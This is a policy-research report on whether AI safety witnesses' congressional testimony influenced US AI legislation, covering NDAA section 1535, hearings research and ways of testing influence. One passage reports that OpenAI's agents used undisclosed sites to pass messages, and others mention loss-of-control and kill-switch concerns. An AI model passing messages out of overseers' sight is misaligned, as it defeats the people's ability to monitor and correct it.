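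Civil rights groups had much better access to the forums than safety organisations, but they do not appear to have obtained firmer language. The guests included the heads of the NAACP, UnidosUS and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The senators wrote that existing civil rights law must apply to AI and that regulators should be able to get the information they need to enforce it. They also asked committees to consider banning AI for social scoring. They offered little to any group seeking new protection against biased algorithms. They acknowledged only that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", and encouraged committees to explore how AI might affect groups differently, "both positively and negatively".

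### The House task force report

A House task force led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu published a longer document on 17 December 2024. It has 253 pages, 66 key findings and 89 recommendations, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024).

Lieu had signed the extinction statement, so at least one of the two leaders took catastrophic risk seriously. But the recommendation that drew attention in the national-security press concerned autonomous weapons. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the task force wanted "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on these weapons, with the House Armed Services Committee taking a lead role in holding hearings.

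The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) welcomed findings that "closely align" with the Chamber's call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach". Under such an approach, the agencies that already oversee medicine, banking or aviation would handle AI in their own fields. This fits Montgomery of IBM's argument in May 2023 for regulating particular uses. It is poorly suited to the fear that a general-purpose system might escape human control, because no sector's regulator would be responsible for that. The statement shows that the Chamber agreed with the report, not that it influenced it, and a lobby group has good reason to praise a report it finds acceptable.

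Safety organisations' testimony to the House probably did not shape the report directly, because none of the sampled House hearings in 2023 and 2024 had a safety-affiliated witness. Task force members could still have read the Senate testimony, or heard Matheny of RAND at the House Science Committee.

Obernolte later gave the subject more prominence. His June 2026 discussion draft, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), opens with a title on "frontier artificial intelligence governance". AI had advanced a great deal in the preceding eighteen months, which could explain the change without any influence from witnesses.

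### A committee on AGI becomes law

None of the six measures traced earlier became law, but a provision on AGI did, as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so members use it to pass smaller proposals that would never get their own vote. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the 2026 act has nearly two dozen provisions on AI.

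Section 1535 ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist today, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess adversaries' pursuit of it and develop defences. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public.

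Senator Mike Rounds had introduced a similar proposal as a separate bill, *S. 2604* (2025), on 31 July 2025. Much of the wording is the same, but the differences matter here.

| Subject | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Systems that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
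| Policy on risk | Not a separate task | Policy for evaluation, adoption, governance and risk mitigation |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical, to maintain appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse |
| Human override of AI | Not mentioned | Part of a required assessment |
| Resources | Includes new funding methods, such as loans | General needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
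| Meetings | No minimum | At least every three months |

The final text gives more weight to risk and human control than Rounds's bill did. It also drops his definition of artificial general intelligence, which the committee is supposed to prepare for. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) had to use IBM's definition to explain the term to readers.

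### Where section 1535 came from

Mark Beall's testimony came closest in time to the defence bill's markup. He spoke about superintelligence to the House select committee on China on 25 June 2025, and the Senate Armed Services Committee marked up its bill on 8 and 9 July. Representative Jill Tokuda told Beall that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats" the country faced, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. At the same hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an "AGI Safety Act", so his interest, at least, predated Beall's testimony.

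However, Beall's main request was for a classified programme to test AI systems, and section 1535 doesn't order any tests. He was also speaking to House members, while the most similar earlier text came from a senator. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* records that the Senate committee held most of its markup in closed session, so the public cannot check whether anyone there mentioned him.

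Rounds had an earlier source in the eighth forum, which he co-hosted and where Russell and Bourgon spoke. He and three other senators also wrote the roadmap's request for a definition of AGI and an accompanying policy. His 2025 bill defined AGI and asked the Pentagon to work on its own AGI policy. The safety researchers could therefore plausibly have influenced section 1535, but through a closed meeting rather than a hearing. Their influence would also explain only part of the section, because Rounds's bill was mostly about military uses of AGI and foreign competition.

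Lobbyists left more evidence of their involvement. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the final section combines ideas from section 1626 of the Senate bill and section 235 of the House bill. ARI says it "helped shape" both versions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA* also lists the steering committee, as a measure for government efficiency and readiness. Advocacy groups often claim credit for laws, and neither document shows who wrote which words. Still, one group could present the provision as preparation for dangerous AI and another as military modernisation, which gave it an advantage over a bill that appealed only to people worried about catastrophe.

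The language on human control in Section 1535 more likely draws on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, than on Russell's kill switch. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Section 1535 refers to "appropriate human decision making". Defence staff would have known the directive's wording without hearing from any AI researcher.

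AGORA lists the provision as proposed on 14 March 2025, three months before Beall testified. That date presumably belongs to S. 1071, an unrelated bill that the negotiators amended to carry the final defence agreement, so it does not rule out his testimony as a source for the provision.

On the available evidence, then, a link between section 1535 and safety testimony is plausible but undocumented.

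### What the steering committee can do

Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could make the Pentagon prepare for AGI, but warn that it could easily become "a box-checking exercise". Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Depending on when it started, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due, and its senior members may pass the work to subordinates with less authority. As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce this, so the lack of a document is only weak evidence that it missed the deadline.

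In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues welcome this as a sign of sustained interest. The letter suggested that the committee focus on competition with China. Senators had also tended to discuss AGI in those terms at hearings.

Section 1535 requires Pentagon officials to write a strategy for oversight but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

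### Other defence provisions, 2024 to 2027

Over the four years, Congress returned most consistently to autonomous weapons. The 2024 act required the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act added annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act also required notice of any waiver. These provisions overlap with safety researchers' interest in human control, but they concern particular weapons rather than a general system that resists its developers.

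Security against theft is the other recurring subject. The 2025 act put the National Security Agency's AI Security Center into law, and section 6601 of the 2026 act directed the center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. Section 1513 of the 2026 act requires physical and cyber security standards for AI that the Pentagon buys. ARI says it advocated directly for that section and helped keep another, on assessing AI models, in the bill during the final negotiations.

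Section 1533, on assessing models, comes closest to the testing that witnesses wanted. But the Pentagon has until June 2027 to write the assessment framework and until January 2028 to apply it to its major systems. Systems don't count as major if they have fewer than 500 users a year or are used only for research. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may have few users, so the rule could miss the cases where failure would be most serious.

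Members also proposed measures beyond the provisions that passed. In July 2025 Senator Brian Schatz submitted an amendment on AI reliability research for defence, printed in the Congressional Record's *Text of Amendments* (2025). The following spring, With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) listed two proposals that mention AGI, neither of which is enacted text. One would add an assessment of China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. The other would make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI.

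The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence authorization bill by mid-October 2026, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A House subcommittee's text from May 2026 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Pentagon. That proposal came before both the Hugging Face breach in July and Chris Painter's request to the Senate in September for more disclosure of AI incidents, so neither can explain it.

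Report language explains why members want something, so it is a good place to look for direct citations of witnesses or hearings. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes 24 items of report language from the subcommittee on cyber and innovation, on subjects from shelf-stable blood to communications with Taiwan. None of them cites a witness or a hearing. They usually open by saying that the committee "notes" or "is aware of" something, without saying who informed it. Two items concern AI agents, and both are mainly about how the Pentagon can use them. None of the 24 is about loss of control or AGI.

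Report language of this kind doesn't cite defence companies or generals either, so the absence of citations doesn't count specifically against safety organisations. Without citations, the language can rarely be used to show that a witness had influence, even when they did.

### Hearing charters and appropriations reports

A hearing charter is a background paper that committee staff write before a hearing. If a charter cites a safety evaluator such as METR, it shows that staff had read the group's work, and perhaps why they invited someone. It can't show that the testimony changed anybody's mind, because it was written beforehand. A charter for a later hearing that cited the testimony would be much better evidence of influence.

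Appropriations reports could be even more revealing because they direct money. The Senate roadmap asked appropriators to fund the AI Safety Institute and tools for evaluating AI models at the nuclear weapons agency. If a spending report gave a safety witness's reasons for such an item, it would document a link between testimony and government action. Finding one would require reading each report's AI passages closely, because a few million dollars for AI evaluation would be easy to overlook. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* alone covers about $1.07 trillion. It is not yet known whether charters or appropriations reports contain such citations.

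## Whether testimony changes policy, and what else could explain the results

A committee might cite a safety witness in a report it would have written anyway, so a citation does not prove that the testimony mattered. The testimony's counterfactual effect is the difference between what Congress did and what it would have done without the testimony, and nobody appears to have measured this for AI hearings. Political scientists have studied related questions, such as whether members learn anything at hearings, whether witnesses' words turn up in laws, and whether contact with researchers changes the bills members write.

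### Do members learn at hearings?

Scholars disagree about whether members of Congress use hearings to gather information or to display positions they already hold.

Much of the direct evidence that legislators learn from testimony comes from members and their staff, who have an obvious reason not to describe their own hearings as theatre. *Using Ideas As My Maps* (Lerner 2017), a dissertation on testimony and financial laws, cites John Kingdon's finding that members believed hearings gave them most of the information they needed to legislate. It also cites Christine DeGregorio's finding that many senior committee staff thought testimony could decide whether legislators pursued a policy.

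In *Buying Expertise*, Esterling (2007) studied hearings on Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and found that members with a greater capacity for policy analysis engaged in more analytical discussion and talked less about the symbolic side of policies. This supports the idea that some members come to learn. It also means that a technical question may reflect the member's analytical capacity more than anything about the witness.

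The main evidence that members use hearings for display comes from Park (2021), *When Do Politicians Grandstand*. She used human ratings and machine learning to score members' statements at 12,820 House hearings for grandstanding, meaning speeches that send a political message to the public. Grandstanding was more common among minority members when one party controlled the government, among members of powerful committees other than the chairs, and in committees dealing with foreign affairs or national security. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat on the House select committee on China, largely fit this pattern when she praised Mark Beall's testimony on superintelligence in June 2025. Her praise may have been sincere, but the pattern makes it weaker evidence that he persuaded her.

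Members who grandstanded more than in the previous Congress also tended to gain vote share, according to Park's research as quoted in Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021). Ban, Park and You found in *Scientists in Congress* that both parties grandstanded more when questioning witnesses from universities and especially think tanks, and when the issue was polarised. Their transcripts end in 2018, so they include none of the AI hearings counted here. If the finding still holds, witnesses from safety organisations will face more grandstanding as AI regulation becomes more partisan.

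A member of Congress can grandstand at a hearing and still learn something. *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, by Eldes, Fong and Lowande, used congressional staff's judgements to measure separately how confrontational members were and how much information they drew out. Members of the president's party were less confrontational than their opponents but drew out about as much information. Josh Hawley's combative style is therefore not evidence that he ignored the answers.

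Testimony may also inform legislators outside the committee. Diermeier and Feddersen (1998), in *Information and Congressional Hearings*, built a mathematical model in which holding a hearing takes time and effort and testimony has some real content. Committee members with extreme views may not change their minds, but the rest of the chamber can still learn from the testimony and from the committee's decision to hold a hearing at all. For example, Hawley might have learnt nothing from Marius Hobbhahn about AI agents, while a senator who did not attend concluded that the danger was serious. The model shows only that this is possible. Testing it would mean looking for new cosponsors and votes from outside the subcommittee, which the comparison of questions and bills in earlier sections would mostly miss.

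*A signaling theory of congressional oversight* offers another model, in which a hearing warns a federal agency that the committee is prepared to pass a bill overruling it. AI companies might respond to such warnings too. A hearing could then change their behavior without any change in the law, and the witnesses' arguments might matter less than the fact that the committee met.

### Witnesses' words in four financial laws

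Lerner tested the link between testimony and legislation unusually directly. He used plagiarism-detection software to find strings of at least five words that appeared in both testimony and the text of four laws. He then removed agency names, stock phrases and other false matches by hand.

| Law | Speeches at hearings | Speeches sharing text with the bill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley (1999) | 244 | 40 | 16% |
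| Sarbanes-Oxley (2002) | 838 | 70 | 8% |
| Troubled Asset Relief Program (2008) | 2,076 | 49 | 2% |
| Dodd-Frank (2010) | 7,353 | 500 | 7% |
| **All four** | **10,511** | **659** | **6%** |

Speeches on complicated matters, such as how an agency should carry out oversight, shared more text with the bills. The 2008 law had the lowest rate, and Lerner thinks this is because buying bad assets from banks was a fairly simple task. In the Dodd-Frank hearings, the odds of a match were about two thirds higher for academics than for other speakers, after adjusting for subject, location and campaign donations. Donors had no clear advantage. These findings are mildly encouraging for safety researchers, who testify on a complicated subject and often have few other means of influence.

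However, matching text does not show who had the idea. Congress introduced Dodd-Frank in December 2009 and held hearings on it until the following July, so a witness who quoted the draft could produce the same match as a drafter who copied the witness. Lerner says his method cannot find where ideas originated. In the example he prints, a speaker named as Bill Foster proposes a three-digit credit rating that also appears in the bill. This is apparently the physicist who had entered the House in 2008. If so, the example shows a member of Congress getting his own idea into a bill rather than an outside witness influencing it.

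All four bills also became law, so Lerner cannot say whether testimony helps a bill to pass. The sociologist Paul Burstein found that advocacy had "virtually no impact" on policy change, according to *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014). He had measured advocacy reported in print, and thought information given at hearings might do more because policymakers ask for it. He later reviewed 25 journals for *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy* and found nineteen theories of how advocacy works, which generally attribute its influence to politicians' concern about elections. METR and Apollo Research have no mass membership to mobilise, so they would have to rely on the quality of their information.

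### An experiment with congressional offices

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment with congressional offices rather than from hearings. In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned 96 offices to one of two kinds of help with child and family policy. Offices in one group told the programme's staff what they needed to know and then met researchers matched to their requests. The comparison group received publicly available research materials.

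Over the next six months, these offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 referred to research, for instance by citing findings or calling for a study. The share of offices that introduced a bill referring to research was 23.3% higher in the group that met researchers, although that group was no more likely to introduce a bill on children and families. Its staff rated research as 7% more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for making particular policy decisions.

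The trial assigned the meetings to offices at random, so members' prior interest cannot easily explain the difference. This is good evidence that contact with researchers can change a bill's text. It doesn't isolate the effect of testimony, because the help could include briefings, fact sheets and comments on draft language as well as preparation for hearings. Child policy may also be easier to influence than AI policy, because few large companies have as much at stake in it as AI companies have in AI regulation.

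AI safety research may also be hard to use across party lines. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, examined papers cited in congressional documents and by ideological think tanks. Only 6.7% of the papers were cited by both left- and right-leaning sources, compared with the 14.1% expected if partisanship had played no part. In computer science, the rate was about a fifth to a quarter of the expected rate. Papers cited by both sides tended to be older and were less likely to be preprints, while much AI safety research is new and first appears as a preprint. The study is correlational, and its congressional documents end with the 116th Congress, before most of the debate described here.

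### Why a raw comparison misleads

Chairs who already favour regulation invite safety witnesses and also write bills. Comparing committees that heard a safety witness with committees that did not would therefore probably show a large difference in the number of AI safety bills that followed, even if testimony had no effect.

An invented example with 100 committees shows how this happens. Twenty have a chair who is interested in AI safety, and 80 do not. Testimony has no effect on whether a chair writes a bill, but 60% of the interested chairs write one, compared with 20% of the others.

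| | Heard a safety witness | Did not hear one |
|---|---|---|
| Interested chairs who wrote a bill | 9 of 15 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Other chairs who wrote a bill | 1 of 5 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| **All chairs who wrote a bill** | **10 of 20 (50%)** | **18 of 80 (22.5%)** |

Committees with a safety witness produce bills at more than twice the rate of the others, although testimony changes nothing. In general:

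observed difference = effect of testimony on the committees that heard it + difference that would have existed anyway

Here the whole gap of 27.5 percentage points would have existed without the testimony. Comparing interested chairs only with each other removes the error, but a researcher would need to know how interested each chair was before the hearing. Party is a poor measure of that interest, as the contrast between Hawley and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, shows.

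The real record has the same problem, concentrated in one senator. Hawley had a leading role at two of the three sampled hearings with a safety-affiliated witness, and he sponsored or co-sponsored four of the six measures traced earlier. A reader who relied on a simple count would credit the witnesses with much of what may be due to one senator's interest in AI.

Connections can also make testimony look more influential than it is. Lerner compared 125 think tanks and found that those with more former federal employees testified much more often, even after adjusting for spending and age. *The States on the Hill*, a thesis on state officials who testified between 1993 and 2004, found that members invited them mainly because of their relationship with the state's government, and less often because of its record of policy innovation. A well-connected witness can also influence a bill by calling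 its drafter. In a model from *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings*, a chair may invite an advocate for the political benefit of posturing. Such a witness would support a position the chair had already chosen.

*Greening the Congressional record* finds that environmental groups gained extra access to hearings on proposed legislation, and credits their scientific expertise and perceived legitimacy. If AI safety organisations become similarly established, more of their staff may testify on bills that already exist. A match between testimony and a bill's text would then be even weaker evidence of who thought of the idea.

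A raw comparison can also understate the effect. Written statements are public, so members of committees without a safety witness can read them. A chair may also call more experts because they expect strong opposition to a bill, which would make testimony look ineffective.

### What else could explain the results?

Five explanations other than testimony could account for safety organisations' apparent influence. Each implies different dates and wording, so checking these can sometimes distinguish it from testimony.

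| Explanation | Dates it predicts | Wording it predicts | Fit with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | After the hearing, and first among members who heard or read it | A witness's unusual proposal | Weak evidence for four of six measures |
| AI incidents | Within days or weeks, in both chambers | Break-ins, shutdown, incident reports | Good for July and August 2026 |
| Warnings by laboratory staff | From early September 2026 | Extinction, its probability, employees' names | Good for Hawley's letter to OpenAI; possible for Sanders's ban |
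| Company lobbying | At any time, often between drafts | Companies' definitions and exemptions, or a missing clause | Mostly hidden |
| Private briefings | Soon after the briefing, among those invited | Details that appear in no transcript | Unknown |
| Existing views | Before the hearing | The member's own phrases, repeated for years | Good for Hawley on liability |

AI incidents explain what Congress did in the summer of 2026 better than testimony does. The kill switch bill and the House letters to OpenAI followed the Hugging Face breach within weeks, and many of the members involved had probably never questioned a safety witness. But the 2023 licensing framework, the whistleblower bill and the bill on testing by the Energy Department came before that summer, so its incidents cannot explain them.

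Testimony and incidents may also have influenced policy together. The breach gave Hawley a reason to hold a hearing, where witnesses told senators what they thought it meant. A member who had only read the news might have asked for better network security, while one who had heard Hobbhahn might have asked for evaluators inside the laboratories. Since nearly everyone had heard about the breach, a researcher could look for the effect of testimony by comparing the remedies that members proposed.

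The timing makes it hard to separate the influence of the laboratory staff's warnings from that of the breach. In the same week that researchers at Anthropic spoke publicly about extinction, six research groups reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more undisclosed sites to pass messages, according to Stan. *US lawmakers seek new AI rules* (Otago Daily Times, 2026) linked the demand for rules to the researchers' warnings in its headline. *'This Is an Emergency'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported criticism of Congress for ignoring the warnings, and *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (PBS News, 2026) said they had revived a long-running debate about human control. All this was about two weeks or more before Hawley's hearing, so a senator who mentioned extinction on 30 September needed no witness to suggest it. The warnings are a much less likely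 source for Daniel Kokotajlo's proposed limit on computing power for AI research.

Company lobbying is the hardest explanation to test, because its greatest success may be keeping a clause out of a bill. OpenAI's spokesperson told Roll Call about dozens of meetings with members in a few weeks but did not say what the company asked for. Federal lobbying reports list subjects and spending, but not which members a lobbyist met. Researchers could still check whether companies' preferred definitions or exemptions entered a bill between two drafts with no hearing in between. In 2023 the companies may even have promoted the safety proposals, since Altman publicly supported licences and Brad Smith talked privately with Blumenthal.

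Safety groups also lobby Congress. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) studied endorsements in the letters that members send colleagues to win support for bills. Backing from well-connected groups helped bills gain cosponsors early on. Later in the process, bills with more supporting organisations and more cosponsors were more likely to pass. Four advocacy groups endorsed the kill switch bill. If its cosponsors joined soon after those endorsements, and not after a hearing, lobbying would explain their support better than testimony would.

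Bernie Sanders planned a briefing for 16 September. Stan reported that Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra would speak to senators of both parties for an hour, with nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta on the programme to respond. Each speaker could have had up to 20 minutes, far longer than a typical opening statement. The trial with 96 offices makes it plausible that such contact affects bills, though the trial tested more than a single meeting. To test the briefing's influence, one would need to know which senators came and what they heard, then look for Cotra's less publicised findings in their later letters and bills.

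Members' existing views are the strongest alternative explanation because they influence both the choice of witnesses and the response to them. This explanation also has the clearest evidence, since Hawley's support for liability and Ted Lieu's concern about extinction both predate the testimony that most resembles their bills. Existing views are a weaker explanation for why a member adopts a new and specific remedy, such as Kokotajlo's limit on computing power.

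### How researchers could find out

Researchers could compare what members say about AI after attending a hearing with what absent members say. There are plenty of absences to study, since House members take part in only about a quarter of their committees' hearings, according to Napolio and Rezaee (2023). But interested members are more likely to attend, so a better comparison would use members who missed the testimony because another of their committees met at the same time. Researchers would need video showing who was in the room, every committee's schedule, and each member's statements on AI before and after the hearing. The comparison would measure only the effect of being there, because an absent member's staff can still read the testimony.

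The small number of hearings is a bigger obstacle. If 10% of absent members and 30% of those present later took up a witness's idea, a standard test would need about 62 members in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Press accounts name eight senators at the September 2026 hearing, so researchers would need around eight hearings of that size. The two samples contain only three hearings with a safety-affiliated witness.

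Late cancellations could help show whether testimony itself changes what members do. If a safety witness fell ill the day before a hearing, the chair would be as interested in the subject as if the witness had come. Researchers could compare what members did next with what they did after similar hearings where the witness appeared. They would need the reason for each withdrawal and every version of the witness lists, which committees often overwrite online. Altman's refusal would not qualify because he chose to stay away. If the committee still published the absent witness's statement, the comparison would isolate the effect of speaking and answering questions. Such cases are probably rare, so collecting enough of them would take years.

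Researchers could compare a committee's witnesses and bills before and after its chair changes, alongside committees whose chair stayed. Chairs leave because they retire, reach a term limit or lose their majority, often for reasons unrelated to AI. Ban and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study the abolition of the Office of Technology Assessment. Doing the same for changes of chair would require complete witness lists and bill texts from several Congresses. Because a new chair changes both the witnesses and the legislative agenda, the comparison would show how much depends on the chair, not the effect of testimony itself. If safety bills stopped when a chair interested in AI safety left, even though the testimony remained on the record, the chair was probably the main cause.

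Congressional staff know who suggested a witness and who wrote a clause. Researchers should interview them separately and soon after the hearing, and compare their answers with dated drafts and emails, because staff may forget or prefer to credit their boss. Researchers could learn more by asking before the hearing which provisions the office already planned. The Hawley–Murphy bill on AI agents would be a good place to start, because its liability standard may have changed in the week of the hearing. Offices rarely have a reason to share drafts, though a former aide might share them.

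Nobody can assign witnesses to committees at random, but a neutral research group could send a short summary of a hearing to a random half of the offices outside the committee. It could then compare how often the two halves used the witnesses' distinctive proposals in later letters, questions and bills. This would test whether testimony can inform the rest of the chamber, and with several hundred offices available, it would avoid the small samples that limit the other designs. The group would need to fix the list of proposals in advance, record which offices opened the summary, and keep recipients from passing it to the comparison group.
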